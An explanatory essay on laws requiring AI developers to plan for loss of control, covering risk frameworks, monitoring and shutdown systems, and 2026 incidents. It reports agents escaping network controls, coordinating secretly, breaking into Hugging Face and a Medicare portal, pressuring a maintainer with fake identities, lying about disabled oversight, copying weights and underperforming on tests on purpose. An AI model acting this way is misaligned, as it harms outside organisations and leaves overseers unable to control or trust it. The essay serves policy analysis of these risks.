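# Requiring AI Developers by Law to Plan for Loss of Control

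## What are loss-of-control risk and a risk management plan?

AI companies train general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that write text and computer code, answer expert questions and carry out tasks on a computer. Some governments require developers of the most capable models to plan in writing for the risks these models pose. The European Union and California already do this, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in stages from January 2027. Each of these laws, or an official code that accompanies it, lists loss of control among the risks that developers must address.

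### Losing control of an AI system

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The worry is about as old as computing, and Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both raised it. The definition usually cited today is narrower and comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed to the report, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The report limits the term to cases where one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

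According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control would require three things together. First, the system would need certain abilities, such as hiding its behaviour from monitors, carrying out long plans and blocking attempts to stop it. Second, it would need a tendency to use those abilities against the people in charge. This could come from someone's instructions or from "misalignment", where training leaves a system with goals its developers did not intend. (In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.) Third, someone would have to run the system where it can do damage. A customer service chatbot has few opportunities to do damage, while a system with access to cloud computing could set up new servers for itself.

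Researchers have seen crude versions of the relevant behaviour in laboratory tests. When told to pursue a goal "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. In another test, a model copied to a new server what researchers had presented as its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that systems at the time could not cause loss of control, because they did not combine such steps reliably over long periods in real settings. They also noted that the relevant abilities were improving, so this judgement may not hold for long. Experts disagree widely about the risk. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

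In the most familiar loss-of-control scenario, a capable AI system evades its overseers and secures resources before anyone can react. Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), describe a slower route. Companies and governments follow ordinary incentives and gradually hand work and decisions to AI systems, until people have little influence over the economy or the state. This can happen without a hostile system or a sudden leap in capability. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on people taking part, and that dependence weakens as AI systems replace human labour and thought. *Why do we need social singularity?*, a 2026 critique, argues that the gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress, which may not hold.

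The difference between sudden and gradual loss of control matters for any law aimed at developers, because a developer can test whether its model is able to evade a monitor but cannot learn from testing one model whether society relies too heavily on many of them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one gradual pathway, in which AI displaces workers until people cannot afford basic needs, and places most of the remedies in how societies integrate AI and provide for people. Bengio and colleagues likewise treat over-reliance on AI, which they call passive loss of control, largely apart from cases in which a system actively undermines oversight. A developer's risk plan can do a good deal about the active cases but little about the passive ones.

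Losses also differ in whether people can undo them. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates the two cases in the definition, where recovery is "extremely costly" and where it is "impossible". If recovery is extremely costly, responders can still contain the system by cutting off its computing, network or power, then remove it before restoring these services. If recovery is impossible, only precautions taken beforehand can help. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research plotted twelve scenarios from the literature by severity and persistence and arrived at three grades. A "deviation" does some harm, and people can contain it fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can contain it, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as with human extinction. The boundaries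 are deliberately rough, and the top grade arguably omits a possibility Gruetzemacher raises, that people could lose control permanently but survive in a diminished position.

There is no agreement on whether "loss of control" should cover temporary losses. Stix and colleagues found that the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show compliance with the EU AI Act, does not imply that the loss is irreversible, whereas several expert definitions involve having no clear way to regain control. The wider reading has an advantage for lawmakers, because if developers had to report only irreversible losses, authorities would receive the first report too late to act.

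Loss of control differs from two more familiar problems, deliberate misuse and ordinary malfunction. In deliberate misuse, someone controls the system and intends the harm, as when a criminal group has a model write malware. In an ordinary malfunction, the system does its job badly but people can still correct it or switch it off, as when a chatbot gives a patient unsafe medical advice. Even bizarre behaviour can be an ordinary malfunction. An early version of one leading chatbot told a user that it could blackmail and expose him, which nobody had intended, but an operator can retrain or withdraw such a chatbot.

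The categories overlap. A person could deliberately instruct a system to escape oversight, which would be misuse leading to loss of control. Stix and colleagues argue that a malfunction without a misaligned goal could also cause loss of control if the system had enough access and authority. Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control under malfunctions, which they separate from malicious use and from "systemic risks", by which they mean society-wide effects such as those on jobs. The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models, and these include loss of control.

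### Frontier models, agents, compute and internal deployment

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. A model can lose that status without changing, as newer models surpass it, so lawmakers need a more stable criterion for deciding which developers a law covers. They usually choose training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model.

To train a leading model, a developer runs tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months while the model processes text, images and other data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A compute threshold is the number of operations above which a law applies. The EU AI Act uses 10^25 (ten trillion trillion), and California's law uses 10^26, ten times as many. A compute threshold is useful because a developer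 can estimate training compute before training ends, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

A count of training operations is still only a proxy for capability, and probably a weakening one. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from refining models after their initial training and from letting them compute for longer when they answer. The count leaves out computation done when a model is used. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation and passes on much of the large model's ability with relatively little computation. So a model below the threshold may be more capable than an older one above it.

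An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through many steps with little or no human supervision. It can create files, take actions on the web or delegate tasks to other agents. Most accounts of sudden loss of control involve agents because they may act before a person reviews their output, whereas a person usually reads a chatbot's answer before anything happens in the world.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. Engineers may use the model to write software or to run experiments for its successor. Customers and outside researchers see little of this, yet the model may have access to the developer's code, computing power and model weights. Stix and colleagues count AI research and development as a high-stakes setting, along with critical national infrastructure and the military. A law whose duties begin only at public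 release would not cover this period.

### The risk management cycle

A risk management plan is a developer's written procedure for finding, assessing, reducing and monitoring the risks of its models. The US state laws call this a "frontier AI framework", and the EU's Code of Practice calls it a "safety and security framework". The procedure borrows much from older safety-critical industries, and its steps repeat in a cycle. For example, a developer might want a new agent to maintain the company's own software, where one danger is that the agent could copy its weights to an outside computer.

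The developer first identifies the risk through threat modelling, in which its staff write down how the copying could happen: which accounts the agent can use, which servers it can reach and which steps it would have to complete.

Next the staff analyse how likely and how harmful the event is. In a sealed environment, they might test whether the agent can do parts of the job, such as obtaining computing power or passing a cloud company's identity check for new customers. A red team may also try to provoke the behaviour.

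Developers then compare the result with a risk threshold, the level of capability or risk at which the plan requires stronger safeguards or a halt. They often write thresholds as if-then commitments. In the version of OpenAI's framework that Bengio and colleagues summarise, if a model reaches the "High" level, the company must apply safeguards and security controls. If it reaches "Critical", the company halts further development until specified safeguards are in place.

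If the agent crosses the threshold, the developer reduces the risk by removing the agent's internet access, limiting its permissions to what the task needs, having a second system monitor its actions, or requiring a person to approve certain steps. No single measure is reliable, so developers combine several. They then assess the remaining risk, sometimes in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

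Once the agent is in use, the developer monitors its actions and the intermediate reasoning text that many models generate, and records incidents. When an incident occurs, the model gains new abilities or a better test becomes available, the developer revises the assessment and, if necessary, the plan, then repeats the cycle. Someone in the company must also have the authority to make decisions at each step, or the test results may not affect what the company does.

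For loss of control, the analysis and the comparison are the least reliable steps in the cycle. Models now regularly identify test prompts as tests. During evaluations, for example, OpenAI's o3 model generated reasoning text that raised the possibility that it was being tested. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests when researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. A reassuring result may therefore mean either that the model is harmless or that it behaves differently when tested. The threshold is also hard to set. Risk managers in aviation and nuclear power use explicit numerical limits, but AI developers typically do not. Bengio and colleagues say it is difficult to assess at what point a model is likely enough to undermine control to warrant mandatory measures.

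A company-wide plan sets out in advance what the developer will do with every model it covers. A model report, often called a model card or system card, records the tests the developer ran on one model, the results and the safeguards that followed. If the plan requires a test for self-copying before each release, the model report should show that the developer ran the test and what the result was. Outsiders need both documents to compare what the developer did with what it said it would do.

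### Four strengths of legal duty

A law can demand more or less of a developer that has to have such a plan. From weakest to strongest, the duties are these:

1. Publish a plan. Example: a developer must post its plan on its website, and breaks the law only if it posts nothing.
2. Follow the published plan. Example: a developer has promised an outside test before every release, so releasing a model without the test is a breach.
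3. Include the minimum content that the state sets. Example: the state requires every plan to cover internal deployment, and a plan that omits it is unlawful even if the developer follows every word.
4. Keep risk at an acceptable level. Example: a developer that has followed its plan to the letter must still withdraw a model if the remaining risk is too high.

A law can combine these duties, and its effect depends heavily on which ones it includes. If developers must only publish a plan and follow it, they write their own rules, and a cautious lawyer will advise them to promise little to reduce the risk of breaking a commitment. The plan may also leave out loss of control. Among the company frameworks that Bengio and colleagues compared, those of xAI and the South Korean company Naver listed loss of control by name, while Meta's covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Requiring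 minimum content addresses such omissions, but a developer can still cover the required subject with a threshold so high that no model will ever reach it.

Only a duty to keep risk acceptable regulates the outcome itself, and it is by far the hardest duty to apply. Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable and then establish whether a given model exceeds that level. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating developers' decisions to accept a risk before release, and computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. An inspector can compare documents and records to check whether a plan exists, covers the required subjects and matches the developer's conduct. But to enforce an acceptable level of risk, the inspector has to judge whether the model is safe enough, using the same imperfect tests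 as the developer.

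## Why require such plans by law instead of leaving them to developers?

Leading developers wrote risk management plans before any law required them, so supporters of a mandate have to show what a legal duty would add. Their argument usually goes as follows. If people lose control of an AI system, much of the harm falls on outsiders, who had no say in how the developer built or tested it. The developer holds most of the evidence about how dangerous the system is, so outsiders cannot easily protect themselves. Competition rewards a developer that skips safeguards and releases sooner. Developers can promise to be careful, but they can also withdraw the promise. General safety law, such as negligence law, acts mostly after the harm, which is too late if nobody can undo it. The state should therefore require a plan in advance.

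Before 2026, people argued about these premises mostly from theory and laboratory tests. Several incidents that year provide better, though mixed, evidence.

### The incidents of 2026

The largest incident began in July 2026, while OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, left each other messages, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for material that would help them pass the test.

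Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from the research group Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, according to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

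OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp what this meant. Their staff blocked the weaknesses they knew about, rebuilt the affected system and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm.

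A month earlier, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents tabled in parliament. The breach happened on 18 June (19 June in Australia). OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, but the company told the responsible agency only on 10 September, by emailing an address for tips from the public. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days later. OpenAI says the agent did not access personal health records, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

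Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure in July. Among 141,006 test runs it found six in which its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions told the models they had no internet access, while a configuration error had left the connection open. The models therefore treated real companies as part of the exercise, at least at first. They reacted differently once there were signs that the targets were real:

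- Claude Opus 4.7 generated reasoning text that identified its target as real in all four of its runs, and continued the attack. It reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 generated text that raised the possibility, then concluded that it was still in a simulation. It published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems.
- An unreleased research model stopped after concluding that its target was real.

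The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also had an incident. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent created fake online identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the first alert and has found no real-world harm.

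None of these incidents caused mass harm, and in each case people could still stop the system once they knew what it was doing. Whether any of them legally counts as loss of control depends on each statute's wording. The agents were also pursuing tasks that people had given them. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and considers its three cases closer to an operational failure than to misalignment.

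That reading is incomplete, because Opus 4.7 carried on after its own reasoning text had identified a real target. Correct network settings would have made this behaviour harmless but would not have changed it. Some of AISI's instructions wrongly led agents to believe that no legitimate solution existed, but agents also overstepped when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. In July, the OpenAI agents divided up the work and kept an attack going for days, which was more sustained than anything Bengio and colleagues could point to in February. The outside investigators found that one in five of the agents they examined "expressed clear interest" in manipulating evidence, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack*.

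It is much harder to say how common such behaviour is. The rates of six runs in 141,006 (about one in 24,000) and AISI's ten in 122 (about one in 12) are not comparable, because AISI had deliberately opened the internet connection and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. A few connected lines of activity also produced most of its 19 actions. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

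### Who bears the harm and who holds the evidence

The evidence supports the premise that outsiders bear the harm. Hugging Face, Services Australia (the agency that runs Medicare), the three organisations in Anthropic's review and the software maintainer had not agreed to take part in any test. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents that its agents caused, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Developers are harmed too. OpenAI's agents also took over one of the company's own research clusters, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had to fly to Sydney to apologise. But a company can lose no more than it owns, and a serious loss of control could do far more harm than that.

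The claim that developers hold the evidence fits some cases better than others. It fits the Medicare case, where Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not written to the agency, and Anthropic's cases, where the affected organisations had not noticed anything. But Hugging Face found the intrusion into its systems before the developer did. Developers may also not have read the evidence they hold. OpenAI says it now spends more than $500,000 a day using models to search about 50 petabytes of its records for further incidents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signs that the company missed or did not act on.

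In OpenAI's case, the information existed inside the company but did not reach the people who needed it. A legal duty to disclose would be enough if developers knew about the danger and kept quiet, but disclosure alone does not fix a failure of internal communication. Requiring a plan that specifies who must be told about which signs, and who can then stop the tests, at least addresses that failure.

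Developers also decide how much outsiders may examine. METR says its review covered 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for a review of only 7 to 13 July. Both periods leave out the first signs in May and the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster on 19 July. METR says that, apart from exceptions it notes, OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. But its investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the hacking, to go through it. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), they noticed no lies in the model's analysis but were not confident that they would have caught one.

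The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and independent researchers to investigate or review the most serious ones. METR has documented dozens more cases across all the major AI companies. Outsiders can currently do this work only if the developer gives them access.

### Competition and the record of voluntary promises

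Suppose two developers each need three more months to finish a monitoring system. If both wait, neither falls behind, but if only one waits, the other releases first and takes the customers. So both may release without the system, although each would prefer that both wait. A legal duty on both removes this problem between them, but competition from foreign developers outside the law's reach remains a difficulty.

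In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. So a pause remains possible mainly when it would harm Anthropic least. A reasonable defence is that if the careful developer stops alone, a less careful one takes the lead. But anyone who makes this defence accepts that competition limits what a single company can promise.

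A law would not necessarily have preserved the pledge. California's statute took effect on 1 January 2026, before the rewrite, but a duty to follow the published plan does not prevent a developer from publishing a weaker one. The state would have had to require the pledge in every plan.

Developers also chose to stop work several times in the same year, which is evidence against the premise. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records. The OECD incident monitor's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also lists a temporary halt in training. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. OpenAI paused again in September, after a model in training got around a filter and consulted an outside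 chatbot. That pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

These pauses were real and presumably expensive, so competitive pressure does not always prevail. But they all came after something had gone wrong, whereas Anthropic's old pledge was meant to apply beforehand. The companies also decided for themselves when it was safe to continue. In early July OpenAI made that decision badly, and agents regained internet access almost at once. In September it was more thorough, having teams of agents try to escape from its research environments and fixing the previously unknown flaws they found before it resumed training on 1 October. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) points out that the company itself judged that the safeguards now suffice. In the September incident,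 the monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began a review three minutes later, but the automatic stop failed and the run continued for about two and a half hours.

Voluntary disclosure has a similar record. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI had been trying to devise a standard for its own voluntary actions, and that a mandatory framework would set "clear expectations", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Shortly before the October hearing, the company told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. In the Medicare case it had taken about four weeks, even counting only from when its security team recorded the breach. But nothing obliges OpenAI to keep reporting this quickly, or obliges a developer that has not been through a public scandal to start.

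### What general law already does

General law acts mostly after harm, but it can also prevent some harm, because a company that fears lawsuits has a reason to be careful beforehand. This works only if victims find out what happened, can identify the developer and can prove fault. Several victims in 2026 did not know that anything had happened. Computer crime laws often depend on intent, and in these cases nobody intended a break-in. In October the Australian government was still considering whether the Medicare breach had violated Australian law. Compensation also cannot remedy a permanent loss of control.

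However, California's law already required a plan when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which is awkward for supporters of a mandate. Things might have been worse without the law, and no plan prevents every failure. Still, the argument for a mandate establishes only that voluntary care is unreliable. Whether a legal duty does better depends on what the plan must contain and whether anyone checks it.

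### Objections and replies

Some critics think the danger is too speculative to legislate about. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told the BBC in 2023 that fears that AI threatens humanity were preposterous. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread gradually, as earlier technologies did, and that people can keep control of it with familiar tools such as auditing, monitoring and restricted access. The incidents of 2026 offer these critics some support. The agents were operating with weakened safeguards, often on nearly impossible tasks, and better network settings would have stopped many of the attacks. Cheating on a test is also far from a permanent loss of control.

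Others read the same events very differently. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote that compared with incidents six months earlier the Hugging Face case felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This is her impression, and there is no agreed scale for measuring it. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* is more modest, saying that two disclosures do not establish an industry pattern but that the risk is "no longer hypothetical". If a loss of control may be irreversible, a legislature that waits for proof may not get it until the loss has happened. The sceptics' objection has considerable force against expensive duties such as a compulsory halt, but much less against a duty to write a plan, test for the danger and report what happens, since this is also how one would find out whether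 they are right.

A second worry is that early laws will fix poor methods in place. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, their study of California's law, accept that acting too early may entrench ineffective policies, while delay may leave society exposed to serious risks. AISI's incident shows how entrenchment could happen. Evaluators commonly tested models with open internet access and the developers' filters switched off, to measure what a model could do at its most capable. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. If a legislature had written the best practice of 2025 into law, it might have required the conditions that produced the 2026 incident.

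Ziosi and colleagues reply that a law can produce the evidence that later laws need. Under this approach, developers choose their own methods and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies can verify their claims. This avoids fixing a particular test in law, but it leaves a lot of discretion with the companies that the law is supposed to restrain. A legislature that is more worried about its rules becoming obsolete has to set weaker minimum requirements for what the plans contain.

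Critics raise two objections about cost. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that large AI companies stand to gain from regulation that shields them from start-ups and open-source competitors. Someone who shares this view will not be reassured that OpenAI says it would welcome mandatory reporting, since few start-ups could pay for a review of past incidents on the scale of OpenAI's. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, objects instead to differing state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the group's estimate that replacing state laws with federal law would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which the group attributes to faster adoption of AI. The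 estimate rests on the group's own assumptions, and because it covers state AI laws in general, it gives little indication of what a risk management plan costs.

The usual answer to Andreessen is a compute threshold, which exempts nearly every start-up because training a model above it is so expensive. This answer is good but incomplete. A start-up that grows towards the threshold will still face a fixed cost that its larger competitors have already paid, and if lawmakers lower the threshold to cover smaller but capable models, start-ups will again bear that cost.

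Some researchers object that talk of losing control distracts from harms that AI already causes. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell argued this in a 2023 statement responding to an open letter that called for a pause in AI training. They wanted regulation to address worker exploitation, the concentration of power and the effects of automated systems on people now. Legislators have limited time, and passing a law on catastrophic risk may make them feel they have dealt with AI.

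The 2026 incidents weaken the contrast between present and future harms, because break-ins at a public agency and several companies are present harms. The remedies also overlap somewhat, since the 2023 statement also called for companies to be open about how they build their systems. One legislature can take up both subjects. In the same week that Kwon apologised in Sydney, the committee heard from arts and media organisations about AI companies' use of their work. But the objection is right that these laws have limited reach. Requiring developers to plan for loss of control will not get musicians paid for the use of their recordings, so legislators who care about that will need another law.

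## What would a serious plan for loss of control contain?

The laws leave most of the detail to developers, so it helps to look at actual plans. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a plan for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the EU's Code of Practice and partly on California's law. METR says it does not believe the plan is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels, so it is best read as an example of what compliance might look like. OpenAI published a real plan, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet its obligations in California and the EU.

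### Scenarios

A plan starts with descriptions of how things could go wrong. METR's example has about ten that bear on loss of control. In one, a company has automated most of its research, and its model has written most of the software meant to monitor it. The model can then plant hidden flaws in products that businesses and governments rely on. In another, a model exploits security flaws to take over computing clusters, at its own company or elsewhere, while hiding how much computing power it is using. METR described this scenario about a year before OpenAI's agents took over one of the company's own research clusters. In a third, which can begin without any misbehaviour, AI does so much of the research that new abilities arrive faster than anyone can make them safe.

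The scenarios determine what the developer tests. If the developer starts from the tests it already has, it will find only the dangers those tests cover.

For each scenario, the plan should state the ability, the tendency and the access it would require. For three of METR's scenarios, this might look as follows:

| Scenario | Ability | Tendency | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model copies its weights to an outside computer | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Resisting replacement or retraining | The servers that hold the weights |
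| The model sabotages safety research | Completing long software projects unsupervised | Hiding flaws in its own work | The company's code |
| The model hides its abilities during testing | Recognising a test | Underperforming on purpose | None beyond the test |

The developer can make the copying and the sabotage much harder by restricting the model's access. This doesn't stop a model from hiding its abilities, because it can deliberately do badly on a test however little access it has.

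### Tests and thresholds

METR lists tests for most of the abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself, do expert-level research engineering, or work out a strategy against its overseers. It also suggests asking the developer's staff how much AI speeds up their work and tracking what share of the code AI writes. In METR's example, the developer runs quick tests each time effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) doubles, and before it gives the model new tools or new internal users. It runs a full assessment before release and then, for the most capable model on the market, usually at least every six months.

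A developer still has to judge from a test score how dangerous a model is, and METR warns that there is no clear way to do this. OpenAI treats a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of the model. It also says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out.

METR's example has two thresholds for loss of control, one for AI research and one for sabotage. A model crosses the first when it succeeds half the time on realistic machine learning projects that take experts 40 hours or more, or when it more than doubles the speed of researchers. It crosses the second when it shows any one of several signs, including an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person more than eight hours, superhuman skill in a field such as hacking, or indications that it hides information in its reasoning text.

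In August 2025, METR's research threshold was 8 hours. By November METR had replaced it with 40 hours, along with stricter protection for the weights. For hacking, METR kept its 8-hour threshold and added a 40-hour one. Adding a threshold seems better than replacing one, because a developer that keeps replacing a threshold as its models approach it will never have to act on it. Models may soon reach even the 40-hour threshold. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents can now recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, a task that would take people weeks. Research is probably harder to automate than rebuilding an existing program, so the threshold may still be some way off, but the figure already needs checking.

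All of these thresholds are mostly about ability. Yet in September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra largely because of how it tended to behave. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. A threshold based only on ability would not have stopped the release, since Astra could have been no more capable than the model already on sale and still have been worse to release. A serious plan therefore also needs limits on measured behaviour, even if the measurements are crude.

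### Safeguards and internal deployment

METR ties its safeguards to a stage of the model's life as well as to a threshold. Their purposes are roughly these:

- Before development begins, the developer must be able to prevent anyone, including the model, from taking the weights. It must also avoid rewarding sabotage in training, and keep the model's reasoning text readable and honest enough to monitor.
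- Before staff use the model, the developer limits what agents can reach, has people approve high-stakes decisions and searches its own code and data for sabotage. It also announces that the model has crossed the threshold, even if it never releases the model.
- Before release, the developer works with customers in settings such as critical infrastructure and the armed forces, where sabotage would do the most damage.

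An earlier version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* also lists the known limits of each safeguard beside it. For instance, it states that the level of model-weight security it calls for did not yet exist. An inspector can do more with a plan that states such limits than with a bare list of safeguards.

The middle stage, internal deployment, matters most for loss of control, but OpenAI's legal framework covers it only partly. The framework applies to released models and, "in some cases," to internal ones, where the risk comes from getting around oversight. OpenAI's actual practice now appears to go further. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a November blog post from OpenAI, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. The company says it trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors every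 internal deployment that uses tools. But a company can change its practice more quietly than its legal framework, and OpenAI has promised to publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days. If the law requires a developer only to follow its plan, it may not require these stronger practices.

### Monitoring, shutdown and decisions

Monitoring has to catch what the other safeguards miss. OpenAI ran recorded activity from the July attack through its expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised the alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The result is encouraging, but the engineers already knew what kind of attack they were looking for. In a smaller replay of misbehaviour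 during internal use, OpenAI found that new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and it judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

Such monitoring requires about 20% more computing power, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A competitor that skips this monitoring can use that computing power to build a better model.

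Once someone raises an alarm, people must be able to stop the system quickly. OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September. The company now has a central shutdown system called Control Room, which The Insider describes in *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Before a model can answer, the software running it must get permission from Control Room. When someone stops a task, that permission ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down or an attacker disables it, frontier research models stop too, which is how a safety device should work. But Control Room can stop only models whose software requests its permission, so it would be useless against a copy already on someone else's computers.

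A plan also has to state who decides. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's 2025 safety policy, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. These roles are clear, although the leaders who can reject the advice also answer for the company's revenue. OpenAI is vaguer about emergencies. Its legal framework describes how the company detects, investigates and reports incidents, but refers to a separate internal plan for the procedures. In the public text, OpenAI sets no time limits of its own and does not state who may order a shutdown. The public framework does not show whether the company has fixed the communication failure that preceded the July attack.

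### How three developers set their thresholds

OpenAI divides loss of control into three tiers. A model in the lowest tier deceives only in narrow situations where someone has strongly prompted it to. In the middle tier, the model does sustained work about as well as an expert and can reliably evade detection, including the monitoring of its reasoning text. In the top tier, it outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, and monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control". OpenAI calls all this "exploratory", except where it concerns AI that improves itself, and attaches no specific safeguards to any tier. It promises appropriate measures and says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but a developer could keep that promise in almost any way it liked.

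OpenAI's older policy, the Preparedness Framework, has firmer consequences because its "Critical" level applies even during development. OpenAI (2026) still calls that framework the foundation of its approach, but the company began rewriting it in August 2026, so these commitments may change.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework took a similar approach, with levels for what the company calls instrumental reasoning. A model reaches the first level when it understands its situation and can act stealthily enough that, without further safeguards, the company cannot rule out that it would seriously undermine human control. Google DeepMind thought automated monitoring of the model's reasoning text would probably suffice at that level. It had not settled on how to handle a model that could defeat such monitoring.

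Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing misaligned goals once the model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The policy had no separate threshold for evading oversight. A company can fairly easily compare a model with its own junior staff, whereas a model that is good at evading oversight would presumably also hide that ability. The disadvantage of using research ability as the trigger is that a model might become dangerous before it becomes a competent researcher. Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026 and now relies more on published risk reports.

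METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* recorded that all three companies' early policies set conditions for halting development if safeguards proved insufficient. Anthropic has since dropped its pledge.

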